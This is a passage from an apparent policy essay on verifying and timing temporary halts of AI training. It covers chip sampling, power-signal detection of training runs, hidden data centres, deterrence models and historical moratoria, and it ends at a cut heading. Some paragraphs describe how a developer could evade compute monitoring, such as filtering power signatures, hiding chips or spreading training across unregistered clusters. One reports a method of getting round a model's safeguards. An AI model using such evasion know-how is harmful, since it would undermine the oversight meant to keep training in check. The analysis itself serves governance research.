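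Counting chips shows where they are but not what they are doing. The surest way to prove that a site isn't training a model is to switch it off. *The Closing Window* describes this as a last resort, in which states power down or disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Inspectors could do this quickly, but the site could no longer serve customers, so a one-gigawatt data centre would bear close to the full idle cost of about $32 million a day.

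If the chips keep serving customers, inspectors have to tell that work apart from training. Power meters can help, because thousands of chips compute and exchange results in step during training, which makes a data centre's power use rise and fall regularly, about once a second. Serving customers doesn't produce this pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a statistical test, based on this difference, for whether a facility has secretly replaced customer work with a training run.

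The test can fail if power equipment removes the signal by suppressing a narrow band of frequencies around the training rhythm. It could also give false alarms. If one test in 1,000 did so (an invented rate), testing 500 sites every day would produce a false alarm every two days on average. A suspicious reading is therefore a good reason to send inspectors to a site, but weak grounds for accusing a government of cheating.

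Scher and Thiergart suggest making large runs impractical instead of recognising them. Inspectors would limit how much data could pass in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still be used to answer text questions, but it couldn't exchange enough data with other groups to join a large training run. This would need physical access and small changes to existing equipment, but nobody would have to reveal code. Installing the limits everywhere might take longer than a short halt lasts.

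### Sampling chips to catch a forbidden run

Inspectors can't examine every chip, but they can catch a large training run by sampling, because the run leaves traces on thousands of chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a Google DeepMind language model, calculates how many chips inspectors would have to sample to catch such a run by a given deadline.

Under the scheme, software built into each chip would save a copy of the weights held in the chip's memory at random moments. It would also store a hash, a short code calculated from those weights, which would no longer match if anyone altered the copy. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, with the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors would choose chips at random, check them for tampering, read the hashes, and ask for the transcript that produced those weights.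 A developer who had run forbidden training would have to admit it, withhold the transcript, or fake one that passed the inspectors' tests.

For a run as long as the inspection period, the number of chips to inspect in each period is

s ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − φ(1 − e^(−fT))).

Here p is the desired chance of catching the run, φ is the share of the owner's chips that took part in it, f is the number of snapshots each chip saves per day, and T is the length of the period in days. The term 1 − e^(−fT) is the chance that a chip in the run saved at least one snapshot.

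Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and uses 20,000 of them for a secret training run. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days, inspectors who sample once every 30 days need to check 11 chips for a 90% chance of catching the run. If they sample every seven days, they need 22 chips each time, because about half the chips in the run won't yet have saved anything. Daily snapshots would bring that back down to 11. If the run used only 1,000 chips, inspectors sampling every 30 days would need to check 242. Inspectors can therefore detect a run considerably sooner by taking more samples and having chips save snapshots more often.

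The full formula also covers runs longer than the inspection period, which inspectors should catch within one such period after the runs end. To catch a run before it finishes, inspectors would have to set a lower size limit and keep sampling. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its completion, if there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the world's nuclear inspectorate had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Larger runs are easier to catch, and Grok 3 used 35 times as much compute as the run in Shavit's estimate.

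No government could use this scheme in an emergency today. Many existing chips lack the necessary security features. As of 2023, researchers had no simple way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and no secure way to check a transcript without repeating the whole run. Even a perfect version of the scheme would miss chips that inspectors didn't know about.

### Looking for hidden chips

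Searching for hidden data centres is slow because there are so many candidate buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts.

Power records could narrow the search, but hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses can have similarly steady demand. Inspectors would also need help from power companies, and a hostile government could forbid that help. Intercepting internet traffic helps little, because the heavy traffic in a training run stays inside the building.

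Satellites can spot construction. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two sites, in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, with what companies had announced, and found inconsistencies. Satellite imagery is useful for catching a country that builds a large new site during a long halt. It helps less if the country fills an existing warehouse with chips, or if the halt is short, because no one would have time to build much.

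Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each chip before it reached its owner. But tracking has to start well before an emergency, because inspectors can't easily find chips that disappeared before it began.

A cheater could also spread a training run over many small groups of chips. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would require countries to register any group with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) found that thousands of unregistered groups could still train a model together over the internet. It proposes also limiting the total memory of an unregistered group, which would nearly double the cost of cheating and require five times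 as many sites.

MIRI now thinks someone would very probably discover such a network, since technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites and any technician might reveal it. A surprise inspection of one site might also lead inspectors to the rest. This is a good argument that the network would be discovered eventually, but MIRI doesn't estimate how long that would take.

### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

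The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has faced a similar problem for decades, because a country could secretly take nuclear material from a civilian site and make a bomb. Inspectors can't watch everything, so they visit more often where a country could make a weapon faster. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the detection goals in the table, along with estimates of how quickly a country could turn each material into metal parts for a bomb.

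| Material | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or unused highly enriched uranium | 7–10 days if already metal, 1–3 weeks if a pure compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These goals applied to countries where the agency had not yet concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear material. It could allow more time for detection in other countries. The IAEA's 2022 edition keeps the same estimates of conversion time and defines detection time as the time available to detect a step toward a weapon.

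The goals don't guarantee that inspectors will detect a violation in time. A country with plutonium metal could finish a weapon's parts in 7 to 10 days, well within the one-month detection goal. The agency also works with probabilities of detection, counting 90% as high and 20% as low. Governments have still found the inspections worth having, so verification that is sometimes too slow can be useful.

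The same reasoning suggests different deadlines for different AI assets. If a halted run is ten days from completion, its checkpoint resembles plutonium metal, and monthly inspections would be too slow. The authority should put the checkpoint under guard or inspect it every few days. A stock of chips with no advanced checkpoint is more like low-enriched uranium, because a cheat would need months to train a dangerous model with it. Unlike uranium, AI assets become quicker to use as training methods improve, so the deadlines would have to shorten.

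### When a halt ends before a breach comes to light

Suppose a halt lasts 30 days and inspectors catch forbidden runs within 30 days of their completion. A developer who trained throughout the halt might not be caught until day 60, when its rivals had already lost a month of training and resumed. If the monitoring hardware takes two years to build, the halt would end long before anyone could use it. A critic could conclude that any halt that ends before the hardware is ready relies on trusting developers to comply.

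The criticism is strongest when the purpose of a halt is to stop a dangerous model from existing. A finding on day 60 can't undo training that has already happened, and as Shavit points out, the model's owner can copy the weights undetectably. The criticism is much weaker when the purpose is to examine one suspicious model, because testers who have the right checkpoint can answer their question whether or not other companies have obeyed the halt.

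Inspectors can also check compliance after the halt has ended. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* compares verification to a tax audit, in which authorities examine past records and can collect unpaid tax years later. A halt order could require developers to preserve their logs, power readings and checkpoints, and to give an outside body hashes of them every day. A developer couldn't then rewrite the records without creating a mismatch. This would cost little and could start with the first emergency order, but it wouldn't reveal an undeclared site or one that kept no records.

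Penalties can outlast a halt too. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* assumes that a cheat wants to remain undiscovered, and is deterred by the chance of detection multiplied by what detection would cost. If P is the chance that inspectors ever find the breach, F the penalty and G the gain from cheating, deterrence requires

P × F > G.

If cheating is worth $500 million and inspectors have an even chance of eventually discovering it, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion to deter it. It hardly matters whether they discover it on day 20 or day 200, provided that the law still applies. Such penalties work better for companies than for states. A regulator can fine a company or order it to delete a model, but no court can do that to China or the United States. A government's main threat is to resume its own training, which is of little use if the halt is already over.

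The best reply to the critic is that anyone who secretly keeps training during a short halt gains very little. In a 14-day halt, they can complete at most 14 days of training, about a seventh of a 100-day run. They may complete less, because hiding a run usually slows it.

### How renewals add to a cheat's gain

The reply that a cheat would gain little depends on the total length of the halt. If an authority renews a 14-day halt five times, the halt lasts 84 days, and a cheat who started on the first day could complete most of a 100-day run. The secret run continues through every renewal, though officials may think they are approving only 14 days each time.

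If L is the total length of the halt and V is the time inspectors need to find a breach that began on the first day, the number of days of secret training before the halt ends or somebody notices is

min(L, V).

If a breach takes 90 days to detect, a country could train in secret for the whole of a 14-day or 84-day halt. In a 180-day halt, it could train for 90 days before inspectors found the breach, and other countries would still have time to respond. By this measure, the worst choice is a halt slightly shorter than the detection time, because a cheating country gains nearly as much as it ever could and nobody finds out before the halt ends.

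A developer that expects renewals will also plan for them. It might not risk a scandal for 14 days of extra secret training, but it could be tempted by three months. The authority can reduce that temptation by making each renewal depend on a new compliance check and by increasing penalties with the total length of the secret run.

### How long a rival needs to catch up

A secret run is most dangerous to other countries if it lets the cheating country overtake them before they can respond. Gan's model of two rival countries estimates how long overtaking would take and how that time changes during a pause. The follower starts six months behind the leader and advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up ideas from the leader. At first, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress.

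If the leader stops alone, the follower has less left to copy as it catches up, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. That is twice the six months that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates a pause by the United States alone would gain. If the leader slows down instead of stopping, in the model it must keep at least about 0.85% of its compute on capability research, or the follower eventually overtakes it.

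In the model, if the leading country pauses for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. If both countries pause, it falls to 27%. These figures assume that the first country to reach AI better than human experts in every field can end the danger from the other. If both countries reach that level, the chance after a pause by the leader alone is 94%, so the benefit of the leader pausing alone depends almost entirely on that assumption.

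When both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but each keeps adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after two years therefore has four times the research capacity it had when the pause began. It catches up in 5.74 months instead of 12, although its best model is no better than before. The table shows how this increases the monitoring needed to deter cheating.

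| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter cheating | Worth the cost to both countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | No |

"Findings per month" is the rate at which monitoring would expose a cheat. If the rate is m and the response window is w months, the chance of exposing the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Each country gets a value of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if both race. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

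2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw), or mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

Monitoring at a rate of m findings per month costs each country 27m. Compliance is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings per month. To deter cheating, the monitoring rate multiplied by the response window must be at least 0.383, so the window must be at least 6.89 months (calculated from the unrounded rate). The follower's catch-up time falls below this in month 18.9, and after that the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

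This is a low standard of deterrence. At the start of the pause, a cheat has only a 32% chance of being exposed within 12 months, and the average wait for a finding is about 31 months. That is enough to deter cheating because, with these values, cheating is only slightly better than complying. A 90% chance of exposure within 12 months would require about 0.19 findings per month, more than three times the highest rate either country would pay for.

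### What would lengthen or shorten the agreement

Halving the cost of monitoring would keep cooperation worthwhile until month 31.8. After that, a country that started cheating would not have time to catch up before a 36-month pause ended. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to pause. If the leader needed one month to restart its research after an alarm, cooperation would last only until month 14.8, or until month 10.9 if it needed two months.

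The countries could also agree to do the same amount of safety research during the pause and to verify it. Gan estimates that this could cut the risk of catastrophe under cooperation by about a third, from an assumed 10% to 6.8%. That would raise the value of cooperation to each country from 2.5 to 2.6, making cheating less tempting and monitoring more valuable. The shortest acceptable response window would fall to 5.44 months, and the agreement could last until month 25.5.

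More evenly matched countries have less time. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for the agreement to start at the original monitoring cost. Halving that cost would reduce the shortest acceptable window to 3.45 months, so the agreement could start.

The date of 18.9 months is far less certain than it looks, because the model assumes the values of complying, cheating and racing, as well as the cost of monitoring. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements. The model also assumes a fixed 12-month window for exposing the leader if it cheats. If growing compute shortened that window too, cooperation could end in month 12.4. With the much higher risks from the scenario behind the model, cooperation would be possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before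 month 6.1, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach by starting a deadly race.

The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive. But in one of its simulations, the follower overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months, and the leader still reaches expert-level AI first after restarting. The general result is more convincing than the date. As long as compute keeps growing, the longer a pause lasts, the faster or cheaper monitoring needs to be.

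For short halts, the most useful part of the model is its rule for when the leader is safe. The leader is exposed until it responds to an alarm or the pause ends, whichever comes first, and the follower can't overtake it if the exposure ends before the catch-up time is up. At the start, the catch-up time is 12 months and a 90-day halt exposes the leader for only three, so the leader would keep its lead even if nobody ever noticed the breach. But if it renewed the halt four times without noticing the breach, it would be exposed for 15 months, and a follower that had cheated from the first day would overtake it during the last renewal.

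## How long temporary halts lasted in other fields

Gan's model can show what happens if governments renew a halt four times, but not whether they would. Governments and scientists have had to decide when to end temporary halts in fields from nuclear weapons to aviation. The table compares the announced and actual lengths of six of these halts.

| Halt | Began | Announced length | Ended | Actual length | What ended it |
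|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American and Soviet nuclear tests | 31 October 1958 | 1 year | 1 September 1961 | 34 months | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | 26 July 1974 | Until a conference assessed the hazards | February 1975 | 7 months | Safety guidelines from the conference |
| US deepwater oil drilling | 28 May 2010 | 6 months | 12 October 2010 | 4.5 months, or 9 until the first new permit | New rules and a finding that the danger had fallen |
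| Research on making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible | January 2012 | 60 days | 23 January 2013 | 12 months | The researchers' own decision |
| US funding for gain-of-function research | 17 October 2014 | Until the government adopted a new policy | 19 December 2017 | 38 months | A new policy |
| Boeing 737 MAX flights | March 2019 | No end date | 18 November 2020 | 20 months | The regulator's approval of repairs and training |

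These six halts are a small and probably biased sample, because a moratorium that collapsed after a week is less likely to have been recorded. Only the nuclear halt bound rival states. The others applied to one country, one aircraft or a small research community, where compliance is easier to check. The stakes also differed, since ending the drilling halt too soon risked another oil spill, while ending an AI halt too soon might release something that nobody could contain.

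### A one-year nuclear halt that lasted nearly three

In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year from the start of talks on a test ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own tests. The year was meant to give negotiators time to agree on a ban with inspections. Talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. A week later, Eisenhower complained that the Soviet Union was still testing (*Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, 1958). Soviet tests stopped after 3 November, and the United States kept to its suspension.

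Each government could extend or end its own halt to nuclear testing. According to Time's *The Atom*, the Western governments would extend theirs if the parties set up an inspection system and then made progress on disarmament. Neither had happened by the autumn of 1959, but Eisenhower extended the American halt by two months because the talks had gone into recess until shortly before the one-year halt was due to end. He overruled the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. Both had objected, Time reported, that the halt seriously hindered research on compact weapons with less fallout.

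The extension ran out on 31 December 1959. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce any tests in advance. The country still went another 20 months without testing, perhaps because neither government wanted to be blamed for restarting.

On 31 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so the next day. Within two months it had exploded a bomb of about fifty megatons. Tests on that scale take preparation, so Soviet engineers had presumably begun preparing during the halt. President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September. It is debatable whether the Soviet tests were a breach, since the American commitment had expired long before, but they show the risk of an informal halt that either side can end overnight.

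### Six months without deepwater drilling

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started an oil spill that lasted almost three months. On 28 May the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, suspended deepwater drilling for six months. The order stopped work on 33 wells and blocked new permits, but allowed wells already producing oil to continue.

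About 40 companies sued, led by Hornbeck, whose ships supplied the rigs. On 22 June a federal judge blocked the order, finding that the companies could probably show it was arbitrary. The six-month length was one of the order's weak points. The government had claimed that seven experts had reviewed the report recommending the halt, but according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2013), five of them had never reviewed or agreed to a six-month moratorium.

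Salazar issued a second order on 12 July, with the same scope but much fuller reasons. No valid order was in force for the 20 days in between, yet the appeals court saw no sign that drilling was about to resume. Salazar had announced a new order on the day of the ruling, and an industry lawyer read a similar warning from another official as a signal not to spend money on restarting. The lawsuit did more to improve the government's reasons than to shorten the halt. Drew (2010), in *The Gulf Deepwater Drilling Moratorium Litigation*, suggests that the lawsuit may also have encouraged oil companies to stay in the Gulf, because they had won so quickly.

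The Department of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* explains why the second order would last until 30 November. Salazar expected BP to contain its well by mid-August and his department to issue the first new safety rules by late September. The drilling regulator would report by 31 October, leaving him a month to decide. Technical working groups would finish in late November, and the hurricane season would end on the 30th. This schedule comes close to meeting the basic timing condition, which requires adding up the time for access, investigation and decision. But the first order would have expired at almost the same time, so Salazar may have chosen some of the reasons to fit the date.

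Salazar could lift the suspension early or issue a new one, which he said would also have a definite end date. He considered letting companies resume once they met set criteria, but thought too little was known to write them. An authority halting an AI training run might have the same difficulty in the first weeks, when it doesn't yet know what went wrong.

The halt ended on 12 October, 49 days early. By then engineers had sealed BP's well, much of the spill equipment was available again, and the department had announced two major sets of safety rules. The regulator had also recommended lifting the suspension. Politics may have contributed too. Midterm elections were less than a month away, and a judge was considering another challenge to the moratorium (Daly, 2010, *Obama administration lifts deepwater drilling ban*).

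Lifting the order didn't restart drilling, because each company first had to show that it could contain a blowout. The regulator had promised the first permits by the end of the year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *First deep-water oil drilling permit since Gulf oil spill plays it safe*. The regulator, then called BOEMRE, approved the first on 28 February 2011 (BOEMRE, 2011), 139 days after the order was lifted. That wait was two days longer than the official halt. The permit went to Noble Energy, which also had to drill around the plugs it had put in its well when it stopped. AI developers can resume training from a checkpoint more easily than a company can reopen a plugged well, but they could face a similar wait if an authority lifted a halt and imposed new safety requirements on the same day.

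### What the idle rigs cost

*Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium*, a report by several US government agencies, puts the average cost of leasing and operating a large deepwater rig at $720,000 a day. It assumes that the lease makes up about half of that. A company must keep paying the lease while the rig is idle, much as an AI developer must keep paying for rented chips. An idle rig would then have cost about $49 million in lease payments over the 137 days of the official halt, and twice that if it stood idle until the first new permit.

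*Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010) put the six-month fall in drilling spending across the whole Gulf Coast at $1.8 billion and temporary job losses at up to 8,000 to 12,000. *New Study* (2010), from the oil industry lobby group API, publicised an estimate that more than 19,500 jobs and $5 billion in economic activity would be lost. Both sources had an interest in the answer. Both estimates covered six months, which is longer than the official halt but shorter than the wait for new permits.

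Early forecasts assumed that companies would lay off nearly all their rig workers, and many people expected most of the rigs to leave. By 10 September, 41 of the 46 rigs were still in the Gulf and most of the crews still had jobs. Companies told the government's researchers that specialised workers would be expensive to replace, so they preferred to keep their crews as long as the halt seemed likely to end on time, but that they couldn't do this in a longer moratorium. A believable end date evidently made the halt easier to tolerate, which is a good reason to announce one.

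### Sixty days that became a year

In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in work that would make the H5N1 bird flu virus more transmissible in mammals. Two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Critics feared that an escaped virus could start a pandemic.

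According to Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013), in *Transmission studies resume for avian flu*, the pause was meant to give the researchers time to explain the benefits of their work and describe their safety measures, and to give governments and other organisations around the world time to review their policies. The researchers could do their own explaining in 60 days, but they could not control how quickly governments worked. Salazar's department was writing rules for one industry in one country during an emergency, and it had still expected to need 120 days for the first of them. Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends* attributes the extension to the complicated issues surrounding the research.

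Because the pause was voluntary, the researchers decided how long it lasted. It delayed their work, including experiments that Ron Fouchier, the leader of the Dutch team, wanted to do on strains from Egypt and China. But they had no rigs standing idle, and resuming as soon as the planned 60 days ended, during a public outcry, could have damaged their reputations and funding. AI companies would be under much more pressure to restart, from both investors and rivals, so the researchers' decision to extend their pause is weak evidence that AI companies would extend a voluntary halt.

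The pause ended on 23 January 2013 with a letter from 40 of the scientists who had joined it. According to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), they supported resuming the work only in countries that had dealt with the biosafety issues, so researchers elsewhere were still expected to wait. All 40 thought the benefits outweighed the risks, although Fouchier admitted that assessing them "is not an exact science". The question was still not fully resolved, according to a *Nature* editorial cited in MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium*. The extra ten months had allowed more discussion, but the scientists who wanted to resume the research also decided when there had been enough.

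### Halts without a set end date

The dispute returned 21 months later, when the US government paused its funding for gain-of-function research after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu. Gain-of-function research here means experiments that could make dangerous viruses more contagious or deadly. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* counts 21 paused projects. The pause was meant to give the government time to write a policy for deciding which experiments to fund. Only the government could end the pause, and it set no deadline for doing so. The pause lasted 38 months.

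The National Institutes of Health lifted the pause on the day its parent department published the new policy. Everyone could verify that this condition for lifting the pause had been met, but it required only that a policy exist, not that the research be safe. Some experts thought the policy left important questions open, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. An AI halt that ended as soon as regulators published new rules would have the same weakness.

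The recombinant DNA halt also had a condition for ending, but it lasted only seven months. In July 1974, scientists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Time's *Doomsday* lists the ones they considered most dangerous, which involved animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The halt was to last until an international conference had assessed the hazards and scientists had worked out how to contain them. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

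Berg helped organise the conference, which was held at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Its guidelines allowed research to resume. The scheduled meeting gave the scientists something close to a deadline, which the gain-of-function pause never had. Their task was also much easier, because they only had to agree on precautions for their own laboratories.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX cost a single company far more than any of the other five halts. Regulators worldwide grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after two crashes within five months had killed 346 people. Reuters' *U.S. lifts Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes* puts Boeing's costs at about $20 billion for the whole crisis, not just the grounding. Spread over 20 months, that is about $33 million a day, close to the estimated daily cost of an idle gigawatt of AI servers.

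During the grounding, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed Boeing's changes to the 737 MAX's software and other systems, and the training pilots would need. FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) records that on 18 November 2020 the agency rescinded the grounding order and issued a directive requiring the repairs. Boeing's main rival, Airbus, could sell aircraft throughout, so the grounding shows that an expensive halt can last even while competitors keep working. But the FAA had clear legal power over the aircraft, and 346 deaths had already shown that the danger was real. An authority that halts AI training because of a worrying test result would have neither clear legal power nor such strong evidence of danger.

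### Do short halts lapse or stretch?

Of the three halts with an announced length, the drilling moratorium ended about a quarter early, the nuclear halt lasted almost three times as long as planned, and the H5N1 pause about six times as long. The drilling moratorium was the only one of the three to face a lawsuit and large daily costs, which may have helped to shorten it. But the 737 MAX grounding cost far more and lasted 20 months, so expense alone doesn't determine when a halt ends.

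In the earlier invented example, a 14-day halt was the better choice only if the chance of wrongly letting it lapse was below about 7%. Only the nuclear and H5N1 halts reached their first end date, and work didn't restart then in either case. That is mildly encouraging, but two cases can't establish such a low probability. Even if half of all halts lapsed at their first end date, two independent halts would both continue a quarter of the time.

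Both halts also depended on people choosing to keep waiting, but an AI developer whose halt had lapsed would have strong financial reasons to restart.

### Did the investigations finish on time?

The drilling regulator finished its report 30 days early. The first major safety rules came out on 30 September, six days after the 120 days Salazar had allowed. The presidential commission on the spill met its six-month deadline, according to National Geographic (2011), but it reported in January 2011, three months after the moratorium ended. Salazar had said from the start that he wouldn't wait for every investigation, and the department expected to use later findings in further rules.

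Work that needed wide agreement took much longer. Negotiators in Geneva still had no test ban after 34 months, and governments hadn't settled their policies on H5N1 research within 60 days. An AI authority can reasonably set a date for a report on one suspicious checkpoint, as Salazar did for his regulator. But if it also wants several governments to agree on new rules before training resumes, these cases give it little reason to expect agreement within a few months.

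## How long each renewal should be

An authority that sets a date for a report on a suspicious checkpoint also has to plan for an inconclusive report. It would then have to either end the halt anyway or decide how long to extend it. Existing AI rules are little help with that decision. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty laws and other instruments for governing AI and found none that fully specifies when a stopped system may start again.

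### Four patterns

An authority can make its renewals equal, lengthen them, shorten them, or let each one run until somebody finishes a named task. The table compares the first three patterns, which have fixed dates, for a halt that turns out to need 180 days. It assumes a 5% chance at each renewal that officials mistakenly let the halt lapse. In the last column, investigators clear the model on day 100, and officials lift the halt at the next scheduled review.

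| Pattern | Periods in days | Renewals | Chance of a mistaken lapse | Days wasted after clearance on day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 5 | 23% | 20 |
| Lengthening | 30, 60, 90 | 2 | 10% | 80 |
| Shortening | 90, 45, 30, 15 | 3 | 14% | 35 |

Equal renewals are the easiest to plan around. Developers never wait more than a month to argue for restarting, which makes it easier to keep staff and find other work for the chips. Investigators know when each report is due, but they have to write one even if a long experiment is half finished. Officials must make five decisions, so the chance of a mistaken lapse is the highest of the three options. If they begin to renew out of habit, a lapse becomes less likely and an unnecessarily long halt more likely.

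Renewals that get longer each time suit a problem that looks harder the more people learn about it. A halt prompted by a false alarm can end on day 30, while investigators with a difficult question get months of uninterrupted work. The developer carries most of the risk, because it could have to wait 80 days for the halt to end after testers clear its model. If the authority checks compliance only when it renews the halt, a rival training in secret also goes longer without being checked.

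Diplomats are more used to extensions shorter than the original term. Finke notes that START ran for 15 years with a possible five-year extension, and that its successor, New START, ran for ten years with an extension of at most five. President Eisenhower extended a one-year halt to nuclear tests by two months. This pattern makes sense when most of the work is complete by the first date. Shorter extensions press investigators to finish, sometimes too early, and give a developer a reason to withhold records and prepare for the halt to expire. The renewal decisions also come closer together toward the end, on days 90, 135 and 165 in the example. Everyone is least patient by then, so 5% may be too low for the last decision.

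A renewal can instead last until a named task is complete. For example, it could end seven days after testers report on whether a model can break into a well-defended browser. The halt then can't lapse while investigators are still working. The developer also loses its reason to stall, because any delay extends the halt.

The US government's suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 ended in roughly this way. According to Perez, the government suspended them on 12 June after somebody demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that filters requests, to block that method, and access returned in stages until 1 July. A named fix can evidently end a restriction quickly. However, blocking one method doesn't rule out others, so the choice of task matters a great deal.

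Some tasks are never completed. Apollo Research, for example, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, so a halt waiting for that assessment would have gone on indefinitely. Each task therefore needs a final date, on which officials must vote whether to continue the halt without the report. The halt could still lapse by mistake on that date, but officials would face that risk once instead of every month.

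### The timetable for nuclear test inspections

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty contains a detailed timetable of this kind, though for inspections rather than halts. If sensors pick up what might be a secret nuclear explosion, a member country can ask for inspectors to search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. The country to be searched can't refuse once the treaty's Executive Council has approved the request.

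The deadlines below come from the treaty text published by CTBTO, the organisation preparing to carry out the inspections, and from FAS's article-by-article analysis, *ARTICLE IV*. Days are counted from the Council's approval unless the table gives another starting point.

| Deadline | Step | If too few members vote |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days after the request | The Council decides whether to inspect, with at least 30 votes needed | No inspection |
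| 6 days after the request | Inspectors arrive in the country | No vote needed |
| Day 25 | Inspectors send a progress report, and a majority can stop the inspection within 72 hours | The inspection continues |
| Day 60 | The inspection ends unless a majority approves an extension of up to 70 days | The inspection ends |
| Day 130 | The longest possible inspection ends | No vote possible |

Once they arrive, inspectors have up to three days to start work. If everyone uses the full time allowed, fieldwork begins about five days after approval, which leaves 20 days before the progress report is due.

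The inspection periods lengthen from 25 days to 35 and then up to 70, and the voting rule changes between them. FAS describes a long dispute among the negotiators over whether an inspection should go ahead unless the Council voted against it ("red light") or only if the Council voted for it ("green light"). They used both. The Council must approve starting an inspection and extending it beyond day 60, but an inspection continues past day 25 unless the Council votes to stop it. A deadlocked Council therefore can't end an inspection at day 25 or extend it past day 60.

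Inspectors also get more powers as the inspection goes on. CTBTO's *Overview of an On-Site Inspection* explains that they may use only a limited set of techniques in the first 25 days and almost all permitted techniques after that, although drilling for radioactive samples always requires a separate vote. To get the 70-day extension, they must say which techniques they intend to use and why they consider the extra time essential. An AI authority could likewise start with a checkpoint and a standard set of tests, and open the developer's training records only if it renews the halt, so that the renewal lets investigators do something new.

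Inspectors who find their answer early can recommend stopping at any point after the day-25 review. The inspection then ends unless two-thirds of the Council votes within 72 hours to continue it. The same rule would suit an AI halt well, because it would make a halt based on a false alarm easier to end than to prolong.

The exact numbers are less useful for AI. Nuclear inspections have to be quick because the evidence fades. CTBTO's *On-site inspection* explains that aftershocks become rarer each day and some telltale radioactive elements decay quickly. Evidence about an AI model can last longer, since a stored checkpoint doesn't decay. An inspected country also loses far less each day than a company with a gigawatt of idle chips, so governments could accept 130 days of inspection more easily than a developer could accept a halt of the same length.

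Nobody has used the timetable in a real inspection, because the treaty is not in force. Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that it takes effect only after 44 named countries have all ratified it, and that the United States, Russia and China are among those refusing. The organisation has rehearsed inspections in Kazakhstan in 2008, in Jordan in 2014 and most recently in Namibia. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) gives the dates of the Namibian exercise as 10 October to 20 November, and six weeks is too short to test the extension in real time. The treaty is good evidence of what governments could agree on in writing, but not of how their representatives would vote on day 60 if a powerful country objected.

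### A formula for the time between reviews

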